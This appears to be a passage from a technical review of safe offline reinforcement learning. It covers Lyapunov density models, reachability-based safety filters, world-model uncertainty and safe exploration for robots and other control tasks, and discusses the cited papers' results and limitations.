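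NEUBAY also accepts a kind of risk that an uncertainty penalty is meant to prevent. The paper illustrates its approach with a choice between two slot machines, one that pays out half the time and one that is never played in the data. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the familiar machine. Without a penalty, it learns to try the unfamiliar one briefly and then settle on whichever seems better. It gains a lot if the unfamiliar machine is better and loses little if it is worse, because a bad try uses up only one turn. But if a bad try leads to an irrecoverable state, the agent may have no later turn in which to use what it has learned. The paper suggests restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

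### Separate horizons for reward and data

NEUBAY's long simulations are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' argument for short horizons, because a planner can simulate many steps and still use a low discount factor (γ), which gives distant rewards less weight. The NEUBAY paper recommends lowering γ when values are too high. Simulation length, the discount factor and the number of steps over which the planner checks data density are separate choices.

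It makes sense for the density check to look further ahead than the reward horizon. Ignoring distant rewards can improve a plan when their estimates are mostly noise, but ignoring a future exit from the data has no such benefit, because after that exit the planner has no reliable predictions to correct its course with. The check also relies on the model mainly at familiar state-action pairs, since it only has to find one continuation that stays in-distribution. Errors can still accumulate along that continuation.

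On the number line, a planner could count reward over one step but check density over four. It would go left, even though that step loses reward, because only left has a permitted four-step plan. Fink's terminal constraint separated the two horizons similarly. The controller optimised over only five steps, while the constraint protected every later step.

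## Lyapunov density models: a constraint on the lowest future density

A density check can cover every future step, even if the planner's reward horizon is short. A Lyapunov density model (LDM) does this by giving each state-action pair a number, G(s, a), which the designer computes before the agent starts to move. G(s, a) reflects the lowest data density the agent must pass through if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then chooses actions that keep that minimum as high as possible. While the agent is running, the planner only has to compare G with a threshold. Kang and colleagues devised the LDM by combining a density model with two ideas from control theory, control-invariant sets and Lyapunov functions.

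### Control-invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

On the number line from the earlier example, with c = 1/8, the states from −3 to 0 form a control-invariant set, in which the agent can remain forever. But an agent in state 0 can still leave the set by stepping right, which is as familiar as stepping left. Kang and colleagues therefore define control invariance for state-action pairs. After any pair in the set, the agent must be able to choose an action that gives another pair in the set. The steps left from 0, −1 and −2, together with staying put at −3, satisfy this definition, but would no longer do so if the step right from 0 were added.

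Control theorists can obtain control-invariant sets from a Lyapunov function. This function assigns each state a number, similar to an energy, that is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else. The agent always has an action that keeps the number from rising. An agent that starts in a state with value 5 can therefore stay among states with values of 5 or less forever, which makes those states a control-invariant set. The same is true of any other value, so one function describes a family of nested sets.

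An LDM keeps a system near the data, much as a Lyapunov function helps to keep a system near a resting point. The LDM does this by linking the value of each state-action pair to data density.

### Definition and guarantee

A function G is an LDM if it meets two conditions for every state *s* and action *a*:

1. In the next state, f(s, a), there is an action a′ for which G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

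The negative logarithm turns low densities into high numbers. A density of 1/8 becomes 2.08, 1/80 becomes 4.38, and zero becomes infinity. Under the first condition, the agent can always keep G from rising. Under the second, G can be low only for familiar pairs.

Together, the conditions guarantee that an agent can stay in-distribution, which gives it the recursive feasibility that a density threshold lacks. Suppose the agent takes an action with G ≤ −log c. By the second condition, this action has a density of at least c. By the first, the next state offers an action whose G is no higher, so the same reasoning applies to that action and at every later step. If the agent only takes actions with G ≤ −log c, it therefore never runs out of permitted actions and never takes one with density below c.

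Some functions meet both conditions but are useless. If no density is below e⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, a function that equals 100 everywhere is an LDM, but it would forbid every action at any threshold worth using. The designer wants the lowest G that meets the conditions, because it forbids the least. Kang and colleagues call this the maximal LDM, since it permits the largest control-invariant sets. Its formula is

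G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ).

For any sequence of future actions, the maximum is the value at the least familiar step. The minimum is this value for the sequence whose least familiar step is as familiar as possible. If G is 4.38, the agent will take at least one step with a density of 1/80 or less, whatever actions it chooses.

### Computing G one step at a time

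Nobody can try every infinite sequence of actions, but the formula splits into two parts. The least familiar step of a trajectory is either the current step or a later one. The agent's future actions affect only the later steps, and the best it can do there is the lowest G available in the next state. So

G(s, a) = max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′)}.

To solve this equation, one starts with G = −log P and replaces the value of every pair with the right-hand side, again and again. On the number line, where the planner with a three-step density check stepped right and got stuck, the values change as follows:

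| State and action | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, step left | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 0, step right | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 4.38 |
| 1, step right | 2.08 | 2.08 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| 2, step right | 2.08 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| 3, stay | 4.38 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| 3, any recorded step right | 4.38 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

The first update raises the value of stepping right in state 2 to 4.38, because no action in state 3 has a lower value. The next two updates carry this value back to the steps right in states 1 and 0. The value of stepping left in state 0 stays at 2.08, since the agent can continue to state −3 and remain there at a density of 1/8. With c = 1/8, the constraint is G ≤ 2.08, so it forbids the first step right and permits the first step left.

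After k updates, G covers the current step and the next k steps. A density threshold on a three-step plan therefore permits the same first actions as G after two updates. After those two updates, the step right from 0 still has a value of 2.08. The third update corresponds to the four-step check, which avoided the trap.

Kang and colleagues prove that the values of G never fall from one update to the next and converge to the maximal LDM wherever it is finite. Until then, G may be too low and allow actions that the converged values would rule out. Stopping the updates early would therefore leave the planner short-sighted about density, though with a longer horizon.

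Once G is ready, the planner maximises predicted reward as before, but only over plans that satisfy

G(ŝₖ, aₖ) ≤ −log c for every k = 0, …, H − 1.

This constraint has the same form as a density threshold, with G in place of −log P. Kang points out that the heavy computation needed to look far ahead happens in advance, so a one-step check is enough at run time. The same G works for every value of c, so an engineer can change c to make the agent more or less cautious without recomputing G.

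### Comparison with penalised value functions

A value function trained on penalties also assigns lower values to states that lead to penalties many steps later, as in the earlier number-line example. But it sums penalties and rewards, whereas G depends only on the worst step.

Suppose the penalty for each step is −log P, and the agent can choose between two routes of ten steps. The first route has nine steps with density 1/8 and one step with density 1/80, for a total penalty of 23.1. The second has ten steps with density 1/16, for a total of 27.7. The first route has the lower sum, but the second has the lower G, because its worst step has a penalty of 2.77 rather than 4.38. G is the better guide if a single wrong prediction can ruin the task. The sum may be better if small errors accumulate and no single one matters much.

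Because G depends only on the worst step, it is the same for one unfamiliar step as for a hundred equally unfamiliar ones. An agent that crosses a single gap with a density of 1/80 gets a value of 4.38, and so does one that stays at that density forever. An agent already in a low-density region may therefore have no reason, under G, to return to the data quickly rather than stay where it is.

The two approaches also treat the task differently. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Solowjow and colleagues, 2021) studies value functions that combine the task with safety, and contrasts them with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a separate control problem. The LDM is closer to reachability because its formula contains no reward. The same G can therefore serve a hopping robot whether its target is to the left or to the right. A policy trained with a density penalty, such as that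 of Tumay and colleagues, depends on the reward used in training.

### Learning G from recordings

Kang and colleagues computed G exactly for a system with two state dimensions and one action dimension. Their grid had about four million points, and the calculation took about a minute on a laptop. Their hopper has 12 state dimensions and three action dimensions, so a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10³⁰ points. The true dynamics and density are also unknown in practice. Kang and colleagues therefore train neural networks in the following steps:

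1. They fit a normalising flow to the recorded state-action pairs to estimate −log P.
2. For each recorded transition (s, a, s′), they calculate the target max{−log P̂(s, a), G(s′, π(s′))}. Here π is a policy network that replaces the search for the action with the lowest G.
3. They adjust the network for G to reduce the squared difference between G(s, a) and the target.
4. They adjust π towards actions with lower G, then return to step 2.

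This training uses the recorded next state s′ in place of f(s, a), so it needs no learned dynamics model. The planner still uses f̂ to predict rewards and to check the later steps of a plan. It checks the first action from the measured current state, so errors in f̂ cannot affect that check.

The policy π searches for low values of G, so it tends to find actions whose G the network underestimates. The same selection effect draws a planner to errors in its dynamics model. Kang acknowledges that the LDM can itself suffer from the distribution shift it is meant to prevent. Kang and colleagues therefore train two networks for G, use the higher estimate in the targets, and add a training term that counters underestimation for out-of-distribution actions. These measures make underestimates less likely but do not rule them out.

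### Discounting and its cost

Overestimates can persist too. Suppose a network wrongly gives staying at −3 a value of 5 instead of 2.08. The next state is −3 again, where staying is the only familiar action, so the update returns max{2.08, 5} = 5 again. The general problem, described in *λ-Reachability* (2026), is that the usual update for safety values is not a contraction. A contraction brings any two candidate functions closer together at every update, so they end up at the same solution.

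A discount factor γ below 1 turns the LDM update into a contraction:

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), γ min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′)}.

With γ = 0.9, the mistaken value shrinks from 5 to 4.5, then to 4.05, and reaches the correct 2.08 after nine updates.

But the discount also lowers the values of actions that do lead to low density. On the number line, the value of the first step right becomes 4.38 × 0.9³ ≈ 3.19. If the designer sets c to 0.04, −log c is 3.22, so the step right passes even though it leads to a density of 1/80, or 0.0125. In state 1, the only familiar action has a value of 3.55, which fails. A planner that checks one step at a time is trapped again, because the discounted G rises along the path, which violates the first condition in the definition of an LDM.

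The discount treats probabilities far in the future as higher than they really are, which makes the agent less cautious. At half weight, for example, a probability of 0.01 counts as 0.1. Kang and colleagues write that the discount treats densities far in the future as lower than they really are, which is correct for continuous densities above 1 but not for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The effect of the discount therefore depends on the units of measurement, even though a change of units is harmless when γ = 1.

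Another discounted update, which *λ-Reachability* credits to Fisac and colleagues, avoids this dependence. Applied to the LDM, it would read

G(s, a) ← (1 − γ)(−log P(s, a)) + γ max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′)}.

With γ = 0.9, the first step right would have a value of 3.76 instead of 3.19, which is closer to the true 4.38 but still too low. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) is a more recent attempt to reconcile discounted updates with exact safety analysis.

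### How errors weaken the guarantee

Kang and colleagues also work out what remains of the guarantee when G contains errors. Let ε be the average error in fitting G at each update, weighted by data density, and let ε_p be the largest error in the estimate of log P. Suppose an action passes the check Ĝ(s₀, a₀) ≤ −log c after many updates. Then for every later step t, some sequence of actions achieves

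log P(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ [log c − R ε e^ε_p / (c(1 − γ))] − ε_p.

R is the recoverability factor, which depends on the system and the data. If the fitting errors are zero, only the discount weakens the guarantee. For c = 0.1, the guaranteed density falls as follows:

| Steps ahead | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 0.000000006 | 0.060 |

A γ close to 1 gives much better figures here, but it also magnifies fitting errors, because the error term contains 1/(1 − γ). If R is 10, ε is 0.001 and the density model is perfect, the guaranteed density after ten steps is about 0.00008 for γ = 0.9 and only about 0.000001 for γ = 0.99. The guarantee restarts whenever the agent takes another action that passes the check, so the figures for distant steps matter less if the planner keeps finding permitted actions.

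The error term also contains 1/c, because ε is an average. A pair that makes up a tenth of the data contributes a tenth of its error to the average, so its own error can be ten times the average. In a continuous space, no single pair has positive probability, so Kang and colleagues can only limit the volume of the region where G is badly wrong.

R is the largest factor by which the agent can raise the data density, starting from any pair with positive density. On the number line, R is 10, because the agent can get from a density of 1/80 in state 3 back to 1/8. A small R means that an agent in a sparse region has little prospect of returning to a dense one.

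The published proof requires a limit on how far the density can fall along a trajectory, but R as defined here limits how far it can rise. The paper itself describes a one-step version of R as measuring a decrease. A system with two states and one action shows why the difference matters. State A holds 90% of the data and always leads to state B, which holds the other 10% and leads back to itself. The density never rises, so R is 1. With γ = 0.5, the bound behind the guarantee limits the average error in G to twice the fitting error.

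Now suppose the fit is exact at A but off by 0.1 at B, which makes the average fitting error 0.01. Half of the error at B passes to A, so G is off by 0.05 there. The average error in G is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055, or 5.5 times the average fitting error. The bound does hold if R is instead the largest ratio of how often the agent could visit a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. That ratio is 10 in this example. If the agent can reach pairs that are missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the theory puts no limit on the error.

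The formula also gives no guarantee at γ = 1, because it divides by 1 − γ. Kang and colleagues prove a separate result for that case. It assumes that −log P and G become almost equal within a fixed number of steps, however the agent acts. The allowance for error then grows in proportion to that number of steps.

### Experiments on three simulated tasks

Kang and colleagues tested the LDM on a hopping robot, a spacecraft that has to land without crashing, and a diabetic patient who needs insulin.

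| | Hopper | Lunar lander | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach one of five positions | Land on a pad in one of two places | Keep blood glucose near 140 |
| State and action dimensions | 12 and 3 | 8 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Recorded transitions | 8,499,511 | 1,650,022 | 1,000,000 |
| Source of the data | Expert with random targets and added noise | Expert with random landing sites and added noise | Standard feedback controller aiming for 140 |
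| Actions sampled per step | 1,024 | 8,000 | 1,024 |
| Discount factor for G | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The experiments compared four versions of the same planner: one with the LDM constraint, one with a density threshold, one with a limit on the disagreement among five dynamics models, and one with no constraint. Each constrained planner had its own backup policy, trained to satisfy that planner's constraint as well as possible, which it used when no sampled action met the constraint.

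The planner with the LDM performed best on all three tasks. The density threshold and the ensemble limit both improved on the unconstrained planner, which rarely succeeded. Kang and colleagues used five random seeds per task and reported the median. They compared performance at each method's best threshold and total reward over a range of thresholds.

Kang and colleagues also showed how the threshold changes behaviour on the hopper. With a low threshold, the planner exploited errors in its model and the robot fell over. With a middling one, the robot hopped to its target. With the highest, it stood still, staying close to the data but failing the task. The designer has to find the useful range. Kang and colleagues did so by running the planner at many thresholds, which, as with tuning penalty weights, is not an option where testing is unsafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding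 Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) criticises some earlier methods of staying in-distribution for lacking calibrated thresholds.

All the planners used a horizon of one step, so the density threshold checked only that step, which is equivalent to using G before any updates. The results suggest that looking more than one step ahead helps, but they do not show how an LDM compares with a density check over the 10 or 20 steps that planners typically simulate. The number-line example shows that such a check can fail in principle, but not how often it would fail on a hopping robot.

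The LDM's training also included extra information on two of the tasks. Some hopper and lunar lander recordings ended early, for example because the robot fell. When training the LDM, Kang and colleagues gave these final points a density value below that of any recorded pair, whereas the density threshold used the flow's own estimates. Part of the LDM's advantage on these tasks may therefore come from the added information about which states were failures. This cannot explain the result for glucose control, where Kang and colleagues did not relabel any points.

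Kang and colleagues used the failure rate as a proxy for how far each agent strayed from the data, reasoning that most of the data came from states in which the agent had not failed. But an agent can hop in an unfamiliar posture without falling, and it can fall in a way that the recordings include. On the two relabelled tasks, the extra labels also trained the LDM to avoid failure itself.

The results also don't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the backup policy. The LDM's backup policy was trained to minimise G and so took the future into account, while the other two were trained only to satisfy one-step checks. If the planners often ran out of permitted actions, some of the difference in reward would come from the backup policies. In glucose control, the recorded controller was already aiming for the task's target, so imitating it might have done well, but imitation was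 not one of the methods compared.

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) write in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* that most density-based methods do not account for whether the agent can stay within its data, and that the LDM is an exception. They also note that Kang and colleagues did not extend the LDM to control from camera images.

### Choosing among simulated trajectories

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the idea of the best worst step to agents that are already trained. These agents are transformers, neural networks that predict the next action from the sequence of states and actions so far. Adding a fragment of good behaviour to the start of the sequence can therefore improve the agent's next actions without retraining.

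To find such a fragment, the agent simulates five trajectories from its starting state and rates each by its least likely step. It puts a few steps from the best-rated trajectory at the start of its sequence and simulates five more trajectories. From these it selects the one that best satisfies a condition modelled on the LDM's, that the value should not rise from one step to the next. A fragment of this trajectory then guides the real run. A step's likelihood here is how often the agent's own simulated behaviour visits that state-action pair, which measures data density only indirectly.

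Han and colleagues tested the method on 12 navigation tasks in which a simulated vehicle had to avoid hazards. They scaled the cost, a penalty for touching hazards, so that the permitted limit was 1. For a transformer trained on cost information, the method reduced the average cost from 1.18 to 0.895, while the average reward barely changed, from 0.389 to 0.392. The cost fell in nine tasks and rose in three.

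Han and colleagues also tried fragments chosen at random and fragments from the trajectory whose least likely step had the lowest likelihood. Both led to higher costs than the proper selection, so the benefit did not come from adding just any fragment. The evidence that it came from looking far ahead is weaker. Extending the likelihood calculation from the default three steps to ten gave the lowest cost of the settings they tried in one task and the highest in another.

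The costs in these tasks came from physical hazards, but the method never used those costs to select trajectories. Han and colleagues attribute the improvement to the demonstrations in the datasets, which are concentrated in safe regions, so likely states were mostly safe. An agent trained on recordings of a careless driver could satisfy the same density constraint and still hit things, because collisions would be common in its training data.

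## Safety filters that treat unfamiliar states as failures

An LDM limits the choices of a planner built to use it. A safety filter uses the same kind of foresight, but as a separate component that can check the actions of any controller, including a person with a joystick. The filter needs no information about the task. It combines a fallback policy for avoiding failure with a function that estimates whether the agent can still avoid it.

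### One cycle of a safety filter

Let ℓ(s) be a margin that is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures. For a drone, it could be the distance to the nearest tree minus the drone's radius. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will meet from state *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

This is the LDM's equation with the signs reversed and the margin in place of the log density. Computing V is called reachability analysis. Once V is available, each time step goes as follows:

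1. The task controller proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the next state and evaluates V there.
3. If V is above a small threshold δ, the agent carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise the agent carries out the fallback action, which leads to the highest V.

Suppose a drone is 5 metres from a tree, and flying straight for one more step would put it in an irrecoverable state. The margin after that step would still be more than 4 metres, but V would be negative, so the filter turns the drone now.

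When the dynamics are unknown, engineers have to learn V from data, and they can include "leaving the data" in the definition of failure.

### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

Castañeda and colleagues built a filter from failure-free recordings of camera images and actions. The recordings must also contain no irrecoverable states. The filter treats any departure from these demonstrations as something to avoid.

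Their in-distribution barrier function, B, is modelled on the control barrier function, which is positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. Some action must always satisfy

dB/dt ≥ −γ(B),

where γ here is an increasing function, not a discount factor. If γ(B) = B, for example, B may fall by at most 2 per second when it is 2, and by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.1. The agent can approach the boundary but never cross it. The filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies this condition, so it can correct an action slightly instead of switching to a separate fallback.

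Training involves four steps:

1. An encoder network compresses the images into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and another network learns how actions change it.
2. A third network learns how likely each action is in each recorded state.
3. For each recorded state, the algorithm draws random actions, keeps those with a likelihood below a threshold, and simulates each for one time step. The resulting states stand in for unsafe ones.
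4. The algorithm trains B to be positive in recorded states, negative in the stand-ins, and consistent with the condition above for every recorded action.

The measure of unfamiliarity is therefore an action's likelihood, with a threshold that the designer picks. An unlikely action may still lead to an ordinary recorded state, and training then pushes B both up and down at the same point. Castañeda and colleagues also point out that training encourages the barrier condition only at the sampled points, so the filter is not guaranteed to keep the agent in-distribution.

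They tested it in two simulations. In the first, a round robot moved through a room with an obstacle in the middle, and the data were 5,000 two-second runs of random actions. In the second, a car drove along a corridor with four right-angled turns, and the data were 450 five-second runs that the researchers drove by hand. The task controller drove the car straight ahead at 3.5 metres per second.

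The barrier function was compared with two other filters, one that required a minimum action likelihood and one that limited the variance of an ensemble. The table shows each of these two filters at the threshold that gave it the lowest collision rate. Intervention is the total squared change the filter made to the proposed actions.

| Filter | Room: time in collision | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
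|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Action likelihood | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble variance | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The corridor tests foresight better than the room does. The robot in the room obeyed velocity commands and could stop at once, so it had no irrecoverable states to avoid, and a strict one-step filter did almost as well as the barrier function. In the corridor, the barrier function intervened much less than the likelihood filter, and the car spent less than a fifth as much time in collision. Some of this advantage may arise because only the comparison filters let the proposed action through unchanged when none of their 200 sampled actions passed. In the corridor, that meant driving straight on.

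Castañeda and colleagues fitted the action-likelihood network to the simulator's true states, which a real robot with only a camera would not have.

### When a world model imagines a safe outcome

Failure labels do not make up for missing data. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with a world model, a learned model that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how actions will change it. In their example, a simulated car moves at constant speed and has to steer around two forbidden regions. The training data include no examples of the car entering one of these regions. When given a sequence of actions that would take the car into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside it.

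A filter that computes V from such predictions will approve the action. The fallback policy is also prone to model exploitation because it searches for actions with high V.

The filter has to check whether the transition is familiar, meaning the current state together with the action. Checking only the predicted state doesn't help here, because the car's imagined position is ordinary. Seo and colleagues confirmed this in a version of the task with no recorded failures. A filter based on the density of latent states alone detected 56% of the unsafe states. Using the density of state-action pairs raised this to 87%, and using ensemble disagreement raised it to 95%.

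Their method, UNISafe, uses disagreement and works as follows:

1. It trains a world model on recordings in which every time step has a label for failure or no failure. A classifier trained on these labels supplies the margin ℓ.
2. It trains five or ten smaller networks to predict the next latent state, each giving a normal distribution.
3. It calculates the disagreement u, which is the entropy (spread) of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide scatter, u is zero. If each confidently predicts a different state, u is large.
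4. It sets a threshold ε using recordings held out from training.
5. It replaces the margin with min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or the transition into it is unfamiliar.
6. It learns V and the fallback policy by reinforcement learning on simulated runs of up to 20 or 30 steps, which start from recorded states.

At run time, the filter overrides a proposed action if u exceeds ε or if V in the predicted next state is at most δ.

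Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε using conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to control an error rate. For a task with a simulated robot arm, they held out 100 trajectories, found the disagreement that only 5% of each trajectory's steps exceeded, and set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps will exceed ε. This limits false alarms on familiar steps, but not how often unfamiliar steps pass, because the method has no labelled examples of them.

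### Results on a car, a robot arm and a Jenga tower

Calibration greatly affected how well the filter worked on the simulated car. In the version with no recorded failures, raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

In another version, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the data were 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones. LatentSafe, an earlier filter that accounts only for known failures, classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting points facing the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time and LatentSafe 63%. But over all of the roughly 10,000 starting points from which the car could avoid the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe 97% of the time and LatentSafe 98%. With 500 random runs in the data, the two filters classified states equally well, so UNISafe's advantage depended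 on the data containing few failures.

The experiment also needed an exception to the rule that unfamiliar states are unsafe. A car that avoids the obstacle may drive out of the image, where the model has no data. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there, since it would have applied to cars that had successfully avoided the obstacle.

The simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle one of three stacked blocks without dropping the top one. The training data were 3,000 trajectories, and each filter was applied to the same task policy in 1,000 test episodes:

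| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only (LatentSafe) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Known failures and ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

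UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with LatentSafe, but overrode the controller five times as often. The filter trained only on successful runs, a setting similar to Castañeda and colleagues', had a higher failure rate. This suggests that failure labels help, although that filter also had only half as many trajectories to learn from.

The drawback was clearer with a different task policy that imitated recorded demonstrations. UNISafe reduced its failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished episodes rose from 4% to 28%, and successes rose only from 52% to 57%. LatentSafe, which ignored unfamiliarity, increased failures to 51%, compared with 44% without a filter.

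Seo and colleagues also tried an uncertainty penalty in place of a filter. A policy trained with the penalty failed in 63% of episodes, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%. They report only one penalty weight, so a better-tuned penalty might have worked better.

In the physical test, a robot arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and put it on top. The dataset contained 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 random movements away from the tower. The researchers replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. Because all 50 original runs had failed, this test could not measure how often the filter would interrupt a run that was going well.

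### Missed failures and needless interventions

Ensemble disagreement can stay low when the model is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictions of UNISafe's networks still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. The images and steering commands probably looked ordinary, and only the car's response to the commands had changed.

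The same study found the opposite fault with a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers altered the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they compared, but often left the task unfinished. It repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and called the fallback policy, and the arm stalled.

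Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one inferred from the new image after each step, rather than treating unfamiliar states as failures. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest V within that radius. With δ at 0.15, the filter intervenes if V is 0.5 at the predicted state but 0.1 somewhere within the radius. The error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, early enough for the car to steer away.

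They then ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When images were delayed, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. But the method reacts only after it observes an error, which is too late if the first unfamiliar step is already irrecoverable. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that it is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

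Randomness can also cause a filter to miss failures. UNISafe deliberately leaves randomness out of u, and its V reflects expected outcomes rather than unlucky ones. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg onto a plate, where the egg may flip depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The paper's filter computes V for the worst plausible next state instead of the expected one. It has to exclude unfamiliar latent states from the plausible set, because otherwise the search for the worst case finds impossible disasters and the filter blocks nearly everything. On a real robot arm, the filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

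A filter may also block safe actions because the latent state leaves out information needed to distinguish them from unsafe ones. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) sorted recorded transitions into groups with similar latent states and actions. If a group contains nine safe transitions and one unsafe one, a filter that treats the whole group alike must block all ten to block the unsafe one.

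In their task, a ball had to roll through a simulated maze with a block in a random place. They calibrated three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions:

| Where the filter's latent state came from | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's world model | 30% | 39% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 72% |

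Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but it hit something far more often. The planner's world model had not retained the block's position, although the block was visible in the images. Its filter's output was the same wherever the block was, and it accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. It still accepted only about 2% of all unsafe actions on average, so the calibrated rate hid how often it missed failures involving the block. These filters checked only whether the ball would hit something, but a familiarity check that uses the same latent state also lacks the block's position.

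### When no familiar fallback exists

A filter can only replace a bad action if a better one exists. In Castañeda and colleagues' demonstrations, each recorded state comes with one, the action the demonstrator took there. At the end of a demonstration, the next familiar action has to come from another recording that passes through a similar state. Seo and colleagues' V should be negative wherever the model predicts no familiar way to continue, so the filter should intervene before the agent gets there. But Seo and colleagues assume that the agent starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbance.

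Mootz and colleagues state formally that the fallback must bring the system into a control-invariant set without failure and keep it there. Applying such a fallback from any recoverable state leads to another recoverable state. Their fallback was to brake, and in 2,500 simulated checks the ball always came to rest and touched nothing afterwards. Few machines have such a dependable fallback. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that sudden braking can spill a hot drink, and that a robot that freezes mid-movement may lose its balance.

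Once the agent is outside the data, V has the same weakness as the LDM's G. Because V depends only on the worst step, the fallback policy may have no incentive to return to the data. The stalled arm in Cao and Bansal's experiment fits this pattern, although they attribute it to frequent false alarms in a complex task.

Seo and colleagues therefore added a third option. If the networks also disagree about the fallback action, the robot halts and asks for human help. In the Jenga task, the filter still worked when the target block had a different colour, but halted the arm when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting suits an arm bolted to a table, which can hold still, but a drone that stops its motors will fall.

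The alternative is to train a policy that returns the agent to familiar states. *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) does this for a robot arm that someone might push off course. Its recovery policy uses an estimate of data density and a latent space in which a given action causes the same shift everywhere, so it can work out the way back from places it has no recordings of. In tests on a real robot, the arm completed tasks that it failed when it only imitated demonstrations. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (2024) applies the idea to the objects in a task, moving them back to where they were in the training data before the original policy resumes.

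Ordinary robot policies succeed much less often once they are off course than they do in standard tests. The benchmark *RoboRecover* (2026) replays actions that take a robot off course and then lets the policy take over. The best of the six policies it tested succeeded 64% of the time, although all six had succeeded at least 85% of the time from standard starting points.

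## Exploring unfamiliar states without losing the way back

Density constraints and safety filters keep an agent where its model is reliable, but they also stop the model from improving elsewhere, because all the new data comes from familiar states. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between which predictions an agent can rely on now and which unknown dynamics it should spend its limited real-world time learning about.

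Safe exploration is the problem of collecting the missing data without a failure. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that every policy the agent uses during learning has to be safe, not just the final one. Stopping the experiment just before the agent reaches an unsafe state may not prevent a failure, because the agent may already be in an irrecoverable state.

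### Avoiding or seeking the unknown

MOReL, the offline method with a halt state, gives unknown state-action pairs the worst possible return. R-MAX, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2001, does nearly the opposite. It gives every transition the agent does not yet know well a bonus equal to the largest possible reward. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty.

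An optimistic planner can learn from model exploitation. Suppose the drone's model predicts a reward of 12 for a forest route that actually earns 9, while every field route earns 10. The drone tries the forest, receives 9 and records the flight. The refitted model now predicts about 9, so the drone goes back to the field, having lost 1 unit of reward on a single flight. If the forest had been worth 12, the drone would have gained 2 on every later flight, but a cautious planner would never have discovered this.

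The number of such mistakes is also limited. If there are nine state-action pairs and each becomes well known after 20 recorded visits, the bonus disappears after at most 180 visits to unknown pairs.

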